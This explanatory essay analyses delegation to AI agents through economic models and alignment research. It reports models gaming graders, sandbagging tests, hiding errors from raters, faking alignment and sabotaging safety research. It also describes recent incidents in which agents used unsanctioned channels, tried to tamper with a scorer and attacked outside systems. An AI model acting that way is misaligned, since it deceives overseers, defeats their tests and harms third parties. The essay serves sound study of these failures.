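Trade agreements can set a maximum tariff and let each government choose any rate below it. *The Theory of Optimal Delegation With an Application to Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2013) analyses this arrangement. A spending limit on an AI purchasing assistant works the same way. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that permitting a single unbroken range of actions is best when the delegator's and agent's preferences are similar enough.

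When only a few situations are possible, it can be better to forbid compromises. Suppose the plant needs either no water or a full litre. If the gardener permits only those two amounts, the machine always gives the right one. On a day when it would otherwise give 0.12 litres, it gives none, because 0.12 is closer to 0 than to 1. Anesi and Seidmann compare this to judges who tell jurors not to settle on a lesser charge when they disagree about a serious one.

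### Keeping the final say

In the table, full delegation beats cheap talk whenever the advice conveys any information. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) proves more generally that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent instead of asking for advice, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty. If the gardener already knew the right amount to within a range of 0.2 litres, full delegation would beat her own guess only for biases below about 0.058.

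Delegation does well because a small bias damages advice much more than decisions. With a bias of 0.01, the loss from using the machine's advice is about 33 times the loss from letting it do the watering.

Dessein also finds that keeping a right of veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. An agent that expects a veto will shape its proposals to avoid one, so they follow the facts less closely. But this result assumes the principal knows the agent's bias. With an AI system, a veto also protects against undiscovered faults, which is a good reason to keep one for serious decisions.

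But a veto may protect less than it seems to. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal who knows too little to judge a proposal will approve it for fear of picking something worse.

Suppose a developer can approve or reject every design that a coding agent proposes. She has time to find the best design herself in 20% of cases. In the other 80%, the agent finds the design it prefers 90% of the time, and on average that design is worth 70% as much to her as the best one. Leaving out the value of her time, she gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 70% of the possible value. She has formal authority over every decision, but the agent has real authority over 72% of them. That share grows as she has more proposals to review.

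Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving up formal authority is that an agent whose boss cannot overrule him works harder to find good options. The argument is weaker when the agent is an AI, because developers can train a system to investigate thoroughly without giving it the final say.

People are more reluctant to delegate than the theory recommends. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, ran a laboratory experiment in which a manager picked one of three projects and only the worker knew which was best. The manager and worker wanted the same project in three of the four possible situations, and their interests conflicted in the fourth. The manager could ask the worker for a message or let the worker choose, either freely or with some projects ruled out.

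Managers often kept the decision, and how often they did so had no clear relation to how likely a conflict was. Those who delegated ruled out more projects when conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts. Keeping the decision was also less harmful than Dessein's result might suggest, because workers nearly always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it mainly when interests conflicted. With a constant bias like the watering machine's, however, interests conflict every day.

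### When nobody knows the bias

The best cap depends on the bias, which developers usually don't know. If the bias might be 0.12 litres in either direction, the gardener should set a floor of 0.12 as well as a cap of 0.88, and her loss will be 0.0121 whichever direction it takes. The economists Laussel and Long similarly recommend both a floor and a cap on policy when politicians' preferences are hidden from voters.

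If the direction of the bias is known but its size is not, the derivation above gives a best single cap of 1 minus the square root of the average of b². If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.24, its average is still 0.12, but the best cap falls from 0.88 to 0.83 because large biases do disproportionate damage.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study this trade-off with the same squared loss. They treat interpretability as a narrower spread of beliefs about a system's bias. If a tool showed the gardener that the bias was exactly 0.12, she could raise the cap to 0.88 without changing the machine. A lower average bias would also justify a higher cap. Bergemann and colleagues find that progress in interpretability is worth more when the average bias is lower, and vice versa.

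Developers also set limits based on test results, but a system may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues start from the fact that a capable system can pretend to be incapable, but an incapable one cannot fake success. If more capable systems are also less biased, developers can safely give more freedom to those that pass harder tests, and no system gains by failing.

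If more capable systems are more biased, testing no longer helps. Suppose capable machines have a bias of 0.2 and weaker ones 0.05. The gardener would like to cap capable machines at 0.8 litres and weaker ones at 0.95, but a capable machine would then deliberately fail the test to get the higher cap. Bergemann and colleagues show that in this case developers can do no better than to set the same limits for every system, whatever its test results.

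A system might also be hostile rather than slightly biased. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a doctor who asks an AI system which patients need a risky treatment. A correct treatment gains 1, an unnecessary one loses 1, and no treatment counts as 0. The doctor knows that 25% of patients need the treatment and can reject any report that contradicts this figure. She also chooses which facts about patients the system may use.

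If those facts single out only 1% of the patients, a hostile system can cause at most that 1% to receive the wrong treatment, and a friendly one can help at most 1%. If they single out a quarter of the patients, the result per patient can range from a gain of 0.25 to a loss of 0.25. The risk is greater when the doctor's own information is less decisive. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and the facts divide patients into groups of 40% and 60%. A friendly system can produce a gain of at most 0.4. But a hostile one can claim that two thirds of the larger group need treatment, which is consistent with the overall figure. If none of that group actually need it, the loss is 0.6.

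### Delegating every decision, or only some

These examples all concern one kind of decision. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a principal should be willing to delegate any decision, whatever it is. They begin with an agent that shares the principal's values but may have different beliefs.

In that case she needs what philosophers call total trust. This means that, for any quantity and any threshold t, if she learns that the agent expects the quantity to be at least t, she must also expect it to be at least t. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that total trust is equivalent to being willing to delegate every decision.

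An overconfident agent fails this condition even if it wants what she wants. Suppose that when it is 90% sure a repair will work, the repair works only 60% of the time. If success gains 1 and failure loses 3, the agent expects a gain of 0.6 and goes ahead, but these repairs lose 0.6 on average, so she shouldn't let it make that decision.

The requirement is even stricter when values can also differ. Herrmann and colleagues assume that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible acts is rich enough. They prove that the principal should be willing to delegate every decision if and only if the agent shares every strict preference between acts that she would have after learning its beliefs and values. A single disagreement violates this condition, because some possible decision will depend on it.

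The watering machine fails because it prefers w + 0.12 litres to w, but letting it water the plant still cuts the loss from 0.0833 to 0.0144. The theorem is a strong argument against giving an AI system authority over everything, but not against giving it a particular job.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bet on rain that pays 1 − x dollars if it rains and loses x dollars if it doesn't. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely and doesn't yet know x. The agent will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. The principal believes the agent is far too cautious, and that rain is certain when it says 60% and impossible when it says 40%.

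She should delegate regardless of the value of x. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent takes the bet exactly when it will rain, which she could not do herself. For any other x, it makes the choice she would have made without it. They can still disagree when she hears the agent's forecast. If x is 0.9 and the agent says 60%, she will want to take the bet for a sure gain of 10 cents, but the agent will refuse it.

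Alice and Bob differ only in their beliefs in the rain example, but in another of the paper's examples, their values differ too. A box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, and Alice can open it or leave it. If she always opens it, she earns 2 on average. Bob learns one of the two values that the box does not contain before he decides. If he shared her values, he would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob's own payoff from opening the box is either 4 more or 3 less than hers, with equal probability. This lowers her average from delegating to about 1.92, so she should decide for herself. A difference of less than 1 in either direction would not have changed any of his choices, because he can only open the box or leave it.

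Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's reach, meaning the options it has that the principal lacks. In their example, Alice has access to three boxes with average values of 2, 0 and −1.67, and Bob can also reach two others, worth 2.5 and 5 on average. Each gets a random box within reach and opens it if its average is not negative. Alice earns about 0.67 on average and Bob 1.9, so she would gain by delegating to him even if he kept 1 for himself each time. But reach can make delegation more dangerous, since an AI system that can manipulate people or move money has harmful options that its user never had.

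### Misjudging how aligned an agent is

These calculations use the principal's beliefs about the agent, which may be wrong. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) had 300 people in the United States make nine economic choices and then predict what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf. Participants earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows three of the nine choices.

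| Problem | People's own choice | Their prediction for the AI | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. People also expected the AI to resemble them personally. Someone who gave away ten tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about three and a half more. Experience with AI did not make the predictions noticeably more accurate.

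GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may make choices closer to what people expect. But He and colleagues think people's tendency to expect an AI to choose as they would will last longer, since people with different tastes cannot all be right about the same AI.

They also prove that better alignment can make such people worse off. Suppose the gardener underestimates any machine's bias by half and must either decide alone or delegate completely. If the bias is 0.6 litres, she believes it is 0.3, expects a loss of 0.09 from delegating and sensibly waters the plant herself, losing 0.083. The makers then reduce the bias to 0.5. She now believes it is 0.25, expects a loss of 0.0625 and hands over the watering. Her actual loss is 0.25, three times what it was before the improvement.

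A cap would have limited her loss. If she had set it at 0.75 litres, the right level for the bias she believed in, she would have lost about 0.11.

### Agents that overstate their confidence

An agent may also encourage such mistakes by exaggerating how likely it is to succeed. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that knows whether a task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. The user either does the task herself, which takes more effort but always works, or pays the agent a smaller fee to try. The agent earns the fee even if it fails. The game has two rounds, so a failure in the first can lose the agent work in the second.

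Honest reporting is never an equilibrium. If the user believed every report was honest, she would blame bad luck for a failure that followed a confident report. An agent would then exaggerate, because it could do so without harming its reputation.

The researchers next had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, the model had to judge its own chances. It was overconfident even outside the game, averaging 82% confidence and 73% accuracy. The game doubled that gap. It also halved the difference in confidence between the model's right and wrong answers, which made its reports less useful for deciding what to delegate.

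Arghal and colleagues estimate that an agent's exaggerated reports would lose a trusting user 68% of what they could gain from delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the agent exaggerates could recover only 29% of that loss. The rest is unrecoverable because the agent gives the same report for easy tasks and many hard ones, so even a sceptical user cannot tell them apart.

The experiment gave the model a reason to seek work, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training does the same. Developers can reduce the incentive by not rewarding a model for getting tasks or keeping users engaged. Users can rely on records of past success instead of the agent's own reports, but those records don't show whether the agent would have succeeded at the tasks users kept for themselves.

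### Limits for each source of failure

A cap suits a constant bias, such as one from a misspecified reward. For the machine with a target of w + 0.1 litres, a cap of 0.9 reduces the loss from 0.0100 to about 0.0087. Correcting the target would reduce it much more, so the cap is most useful when nobody can retrain the machine, or when its bias might be larger than people think.

A cap doesn't help with the machine that learned in a cool spring never to give more than 0.8 litres. The gardener should instead let it water only in conditions its makers tested. If she can recognise hot days and gives 0.9 litres herself on those days, the average loss falls from 0.0027 to about 0.0007. A shop that has tested an AI assistant only on small refunds could likewise let it handle those and send large ones to staff. Untested conditions are difficult to recognise, since they may differ from the tested ones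 in a way that nobody thought to record.

When communication is limited, whoever has the relevant information should make the decision. The gardener who can communicate w only through a dial with five settings could avoid the resulting loss by watering the plant herself, if the plant is worth her time. If the machine has the information and shares her goal, it should do the watering, which is consistent with Garber and colleagues' results.

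A person and an AI agent often each know something the other doesn't, and they may be able to divide the decision. For example, an AI assistant can search a shop's payment records for customers who paid twice, while the owner decides whether to refund them or offer them credit.

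## Failures with more than one source

So far the watering machine has had only one fault at a time. Now suppose its makers reward it for giving w + 0.1 litres and also train it only in spring, when w never rises above 0.8. It learns to give w + 0.1 litres, up to a limit of 0.9. Its average loss in use is about 0.0087, slightly less than the 0.0100 from the wrong target alone, because on hot days the limit partly cancels the error in the target.

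If the makers widen the training first, the machine gives 0.1 litres too much on hot days as well, and the loss rises to 0.0100. If they correct the target first, the loss falls to 0.0027, and widening the training then brings it to 0. Makers who started by widening the training might conclude that it doesn't work and abandon a repair they need.

The machine's two faults are independent of each other. In AI systems, one fault can also cause another.

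### How a wrong reward can teach a worse goal

A grader that accepts cheating rewards the wrong thing, and a model trained on it will probably cheat and may also learn to cheat more broadly. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues found that training language models on mild forms of gaming sometimes led them to tamper with their own reward.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a model trained on coding environments from the company's real training, which it could beat by cheating. The model learned to cheat, but it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned, although the training had not rewarded these other actions.

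In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) built an open version of the experiment. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a set of 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so honest solutions failed. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

The researchers then tested the models in situations unrelated to code. In one, the model is an assistant at a trading firm. It learns that the firm will expand its role if one more human manager is found to have broken the rules, and it can invent a violation. Misalignment scores across all the tests rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to do so. Closing the loopholes before training also prevented most of the damage, which suggests that the faulty reward caused both the cheating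 and the wider misalignment.

The effect does not always appear. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the training always led to cheating, but the broader misalignment varied between models and runs. The second paper found no broader misalignment in its own experiment, but its model rarely managed to cheat and so had little cheating to generalise from.

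### Changing what a cheat means

Developers rarely find every loophole before training. Inoculation prompting, which permits or requests the bad behaviour during training only, can limit the damage from the loopholes they miss. Jose and Stastny told their models that their only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never cheated.

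Bayes' rule helps explain why. Suppose a learner is deciding between the goals "do what the developers want" and "win by any means". If the developers haven't said that cheating is fine, a cheat has a probability of, say, 0.05 under the first goal and 0.95 under the second, so each rewarded cheat multiplies the odds of "win by any means" by 19. If they have said it, the probability is 0.95 under both goals, and the odds don't change. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that training determines a model's motives less tightly than its actions, so developers may be able to preserve good motives even when the training rewards bad actions.

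The inoculation prompt has to make the bad behaviour unsurprising. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that inoculation works better when the prompt brings out the behaviour in the untrained model. The paper's own prompts often didn't bring it out, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests.

Jose and Stastny also tried to deliver the same message before the reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended this view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Misalignment scores ranged across runs from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them.

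Similar documents did work when they linked reward hacking to something new. When the documents said that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, the model gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny infer that documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model, and a larger or better set of documents might have more effect. Still, the model's stated opinion of cheating poorly predicted how learning to cheat would change it.

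Inoculation can fail because the inoculated examples also fit a third goal, "behave badly when the prompt looks like this", which the two-goal calculation leaves out. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when the prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if the two prompts had opposite meanings. They also retested the control experiment in which users had asked for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on that data did give misaligned answers when the test questions included cues from the training prompts.

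Other experiments had similar results. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model's misalignment score on familiar kinds of question was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt, 0.38 with one that suggested a sandbox and 0.51 with one that suggested quarantine. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that best revived a suppressed behaviour produced internal states close to those the model had during inoculated training. Similarity in wording predicted revival less well, so developers can't find all the triggers by looking for prompts worded like the inoculation prompt.

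Dubiński and colleagues found less of this hidden misalignment when a model trained on its own outputs, as it does in reinforcement learning, or when the training examples included reasoning, but neither eliminated it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) narrows the triggers by adding the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. Clean examples get neutral, unrelated or opposite prompts, which teaches the model not to show the trait in response to those prompts.

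### When raters see only part of the work

A reward can also be wrong because the people who supply it lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies training in which the agent sees everything that happens but its human raters see only part of it.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install a program. The numbers here are made up. A successful installation is worth 6 to the user and doing nothing is worth 0. A failed installation is worth −4, or −5 if the agent hides the error messages, because the user then has more trouble repairing it. The installation works half the time.

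The rater sees only a log. If the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent failed and hid the errors and an 80% chance that it did nothing. The rater therefore values an empty log at 0.2 × −5 = −1.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −1.0 |

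Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide errors, and collecting more ratings would teach this behavior more reliably. The agent earns a higher rating for hiding something the user needs to know, whereas the assistants studied by Emmons and colleagues hid things because doing so helped the user.

A more suspicious rater would solve the problem in this case. Showing errors gets the better rating once the rater thinks an empty log means a hidden failure more than 80% of the time. But if the installation works only one time in ten, the agent should do nothing, and no level of suspicion teaches it that. Hiding errors gets the highest rating below 80%, and an honest attempt gets it above 80%, although the attempt's true value is −3. At 90%, for example, the rater values an empty log at −4.5, so the agent is better off attempting the installation and showing any errors than leaving the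 computer alone.

Lang and colleagues prove that one of two things must happen whenever training on partial views prefers a worse way of behaving to the best one. For any way of behaving,

average rating = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The worse behaviour has a higher rating than the best behaviour but a lower true value, so the raters must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, as with the hidden errors. They call the second overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to look better, as with the hopeless installation. A student overjustifies by spending a whole meeting proving to a supervisor that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan next week's.

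The proof assumes that the same events always give the rater the same view. It also assumes unlimited comparisons, a standard model of how raters make mistakes, and a training method that does not account for what raters cannot see. Real raters may be less consistent, but this would probably not make their ratings safer.

Developers can correct for the missing information if they know what raters see and believe. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had chosen the wrong action, and the corrected method chose the right one in three. It failed in the fourth because different goals can produce exactly the same ratings. For instance, if a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden errors, developers can learn only an average value for the two cases from the ratings. The ratings were also ambiguous in one of the three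 successes, and Lang and colleagues attribute the right choice there to luck.

A more dependable fix is to show the rater what happened. If the log always recorded whether the installation had failed, the ratings in the example would equal the true values. When full inspection takes too long, developers could combine many quick ratings with a smaller number of thorough ones.

### When varied training favours reward-seeking

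Varied training is the main remedy for misgeneralised values, but it may encourage a different wrong goal. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more diverse reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to become a reward-seeker.

A reward-seeking model works out what its grader will reward and acts on that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, stresses that this differs from reward hacking. A model is seeking reward without hacking if it could cheat on a test but refrains because a grader would probably notice. The boat that circled to collect power-ups was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a grader.

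*Physics of RL* proposes a toy model of the mechanism. In each environment, an agent can either reason about reward or rely on skills it has learned for that environment. If reasoning about reward scores better at first, training reinforces it, but its advantage shrinks as those skills improve.

As a simplified example, suppose the odds that an agent reasons about reward start at 1 to 1,000 and double every 100 updates as long as this reasoning has an advantage over local skill. In a single environment, local skill catches up after 100 updates, so the odds double only once, to 1 to 500. Suppose instead that 1,000 updates are divided equally among ten environments. If local skills don't transfer between environments, the agent needs 100 updates to learn each one, and reasoning about reward keeps its advantage for the whole run. If reward-seeking does transfer, its odds double ten times, to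 1,024 to 1,000, and the agent reasons about reward about half the time.

The result depends on which habits transfer. Careful reasoning is also useful in many environments, and if it transferred as well as reward-seeking, variety would not favour reward-seeking in this way. The toy model also sorts every attempt into two types and assumes that effects from different environments add up. Its author sees little point in analysing it further until experiments confirm some of its features.

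Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training pipelines. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis about variety. Evidence on whether real training produces reward-seekers is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 became more sensitive during training to what its grader would reward, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3. Neither study tested the hypothesis directly, because both compared earlier and later versions of a model rather than changing only the variety of the training.

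If the hypothesis is right, wider training makes grader quality more important. A model that has learned one trick will misbehave where that trick works, but a capable reward-seeker may look for flaws in any grader. Where the graders are sound, a reward-seeker does good work during training, so its scores give developers no reason to worry.

Developers should still be able to make reward-seeking less likely by improving graders and writing clearer tasks. Thinking about the grader helps a model most when the grader accepts shortcuts or when the task is so vague that the model has to guess what will score well.

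### Which repair to make first

A developer training a new model should normally begin by improving what the raters can see. A reward based on their judgments will have the same blind spots, and rewording the rating instructions won't show them a hidden error message. Giving raters clearer evidence may also reveal faults in the reward that nobody had suspected.

The next step is to correct the graders before reinforcement learning starts, because later repairs can hide learned misbehavior without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The models did well on ordinary test questions but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt had a coding format.

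Mixing the good examples in from the start did not solve the problem either. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a Python template.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how fixing one bias in a reward can redirect the model towards others. After each correction, developers should therefore check that the original bias has gone and look for new ways the model could exploit the reward.

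Inoculation prompting suits the flaws that remain, and developers have to apply it during the same training run. It is a poor substitute for correcting a grader because it does not stop the cheating, and a coding assistant that cheats still delivers broken software even if it isn't malicious. Jose and Stastny also note that inoculation prompting can make a model learn to cheat sooner.

Developers should then widen the training, checking the grader in each new environment before adding it. They shouldn't wait until every grader is perfect, because narrow training has its own dangers. They can start with environments that have exact checks, such as computer-verified proofs, but should leave out those that rely on a hurried rater's impression until the rater can see more of the work.

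A business that buys a finished model cannot follow this order. It can improve the information that passes between the model and its users, but it may be unable to correct the original reward or the goal the model learned from it. Until the developer corrects them, the business can only limit what the model is allowed to do.

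## Finding out which source is at work

Developers can rarely tell from a single piece of bad behaviour which source caused it. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant to take back a kettle bought six weeks ago. The kettle has a dangerous fault, so the shop's owner would want to give a refund, but the assistant refuses.

When a shop's AI assistant wrongly refuses to refund a faulty product after 30 days, the customer gets the same refusal whichever of three causes is responsible. The grader used in training may have penalized any refund after 30 days. Or the grader may have been right, but every late claim in training came from someone who had changed their mind, so the assistant learned to refuse all late claims. Or the assistant may refund faulty goods of any age but not know that this product is faulty, because only the shop's owner has seen the manufacturer's recall notice.

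### Three interventions

To diagnose the refusal, the makers can use the repair test, changing one thing at a time and predicting the result in advance.

To change the specification but keep the situations, they can replace the grader's marks with the owner's verdicts and retrain on the same claims. If the old grader was penalising refunds that the owner would have paid, the assistant will start to pay them. If the old grader was right, the owner's verdicts will match its marks on every claim in the set, and the assistant will learn the same rule.

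They can also keep the grader and add late claims for faulty goods to the training situations. If the grader favours refunds for these claims, an assistant that had learned to refuse all late claims will now lose marks for refusing them. But if the grader penalises every late refund, the assistant will go on refusing.

Finally, they can give the assistant and the owner each other's information, which needs no retraining. If the assistant refused only because it lacked the recall notice, it will pay once it sees the notice. The owner should also look at everything the assistant saw, because she may be the one missing something. If the records show that the customer already received a replacement kettle, the assistant was right to refuse and there is no failure to explain.

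| Intervention | Misspecified values | Misgeneralised values | Communication limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the owner's verdicts on the same claims | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Add late claims for faulty goods, with the same grader | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Share the recall notice and the records | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

The exchange of information is a sensible first step because it takes minutes and a business can do it without access to the training. Retraining is slower and can change a model in unintended ways, so the makers should also retrain a second copy with nothing changed and compare the two.

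Information can also work as a hint. An assistant that receives a recall notice might grant a refund because the notice suggests that someone wants one. The owner can check this by showing the assistant a notice about a different product. If it grants the refund then too, the missing fact was not why it had refused.

Adding the right rule to the prompt is easier than changing the grader and can be tried in its place. If the rule fails, as METR's prompts against cheating did, we can conclude little, because a faulty reward in training could still be the cause.

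### Why a good test record may not be informative

All these predictions depend on the agent behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed under what conditions behaviour can reveal what someone is like. Suppose employers pay £10,000 more to workers they believe are able, and a course takes effort that able workers would put in for £4,000 but others only for £15,000. Only able workers will take the course, so employers can rely on the certificate as a sign of ability. The course is a costly signal, an act that conveys information because it is harder or more expensive for one type of person than for another.

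If the course became so easy that everyone valued the effort at £1,000 or £2,000, everyone might take it, and employers could learn nothing from the certificate. Economists call this pooling because different types of people behave alike.

Good behaviour in a test is a costly signal only if a misaligned agent has to give up something it wants to behave well. An agent that mistakes the test for real use gives up what it believes is an opportunity to get what it wants. If it recognises the test, it knows the opportunity isn't real and gives up nothing by behaving well. It also has a reason to pass, since developers may retrain a model that fails.

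Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that an agent is misaligned. They give it 20 independent tests, and it passes them all. A misaligned agent that didn't recognise the tests would fail each one 10% of the time, and an aligned agent would never fail. A misaligned agent would then have a 0.9²⁰ chance, or about 12%, of passing all 20. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this agent is misaligned falls to

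(0.1 × 0.9²⁰) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9²⁰ + 0.9) = 1.3%

If a misaligned agent would recognise 16 of the 20 tests and behave well in them, only the other four provide any evidence. The exponent drops from 20 to 4, and the probability of misalignment falls only from 10% to 6.8%. If the agent would recognise all 20, the probability stays at 10%.

Developers usually don't know how many tests a model recognises. If they think a misaligned agent would be equally likely to recognise all their tests or none, 20 passes bring the probability of misalignment down to 5.9%. Thousands more passes would not bring it below about 5.3%, because they would not reduce the chance that the agent is misaligned and recognises every test.

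The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or more aware of being evaluated.

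Developers can investigate such a disagreement by varying how recognisable the test is, as peralice did by announcing a benchmark in the prompt. They can also review records of real use, where a misaligned agent has opportunities to give up.

Reading a model's reasoning helps, but a model can take account of a grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled episodes from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the model's internal activations showed signs of awareness of a grader, although neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading.

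### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can also find out what a model is pursuing by changing its beliefs about its grader while keeping the task the same. In the experiment described earlier, a late version of OpenAI's o3 broke a promise far more often when it believed its grader rewarded finishing the task.

The design has to make the model believe that two parties want conflicting things. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues changed a model's belief about only one party's wishes and could not tell whom the model was trying to please. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read invented documents saying that European law required a certain coding style. It adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law. If the documents also say that the leadership prefers a different style, the model can no longer make that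 inference and has to choose between the two styles.

The researchers therefore set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against one another in pairs, using three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. For each pair and each choice, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on documents in which the first party favored one option and the second favored the other, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They did this for four versions of o3, taken from early to late in the same training run, which made 36 copies of each version.

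Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whichever party opposed it, though the trend was strong in some tests and uncertain in others. When neither party was the grader, the models' leanings changed comparatively little over the run. This counts against the explanation that later versions had simply become better at acting on any document they read. The researchers also repeated the experiment on honesty with a task in which a model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports. Beliefs about the grader again had a much larger effect on the late version than on the early one.

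The method also gave sensible results on models whose aims the researchers had better reason to know. They trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership, and the method identified the right party in most tests. It did worst with the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests. They then tested the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to cheat. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, up from 33 before that training. In the other, it was 15, up from 2.

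A large shift towards the grader means that the model has learned to follow its grader where the grader and the developers disagree. Developers cannot tell from the shift whether a faulty grader taught the model to do this or the model learned it from correct rewards. To find out, they would have to correct the graders and repeat the training. The results from the cheating models suggest that faulty graders can at least strengthen the tendency.

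If a new model shows no shift, the result is harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so the model may never have taken in the new beliefs. They also warn that a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its preferences.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what they did and why. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

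The agents seemed to be trying to pass the test. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, explains that the agents quickly found a general way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had clearly cheated. The most common reason they gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others joined to get solutions to particular tasks, or for shared infrastructure and credentials. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

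Missing information explains part of this. The agents were wrong about the scorer, and they would have had much less reason to study it if they had known the truth. But they were already cheating by then, and with the right information they might just have submitted their stolen answers. A communication limit therefore cannot be the only source.

The test does not seem to have rewarded cheating. ExploitGym tells a model to use one specific vulnerability in each task and fails it for using any other, according to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, although OpenAI may have changed the instructions. If a misspecified reward caused the cheating, it more likely did so in earlier training. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls reward hacking "a common problem in training and evaluations" in a heading. Greenblatt also notes OpenAI's disclosure that agents had been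 using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If the boards helped the agents score better, training would have rewarded using them.

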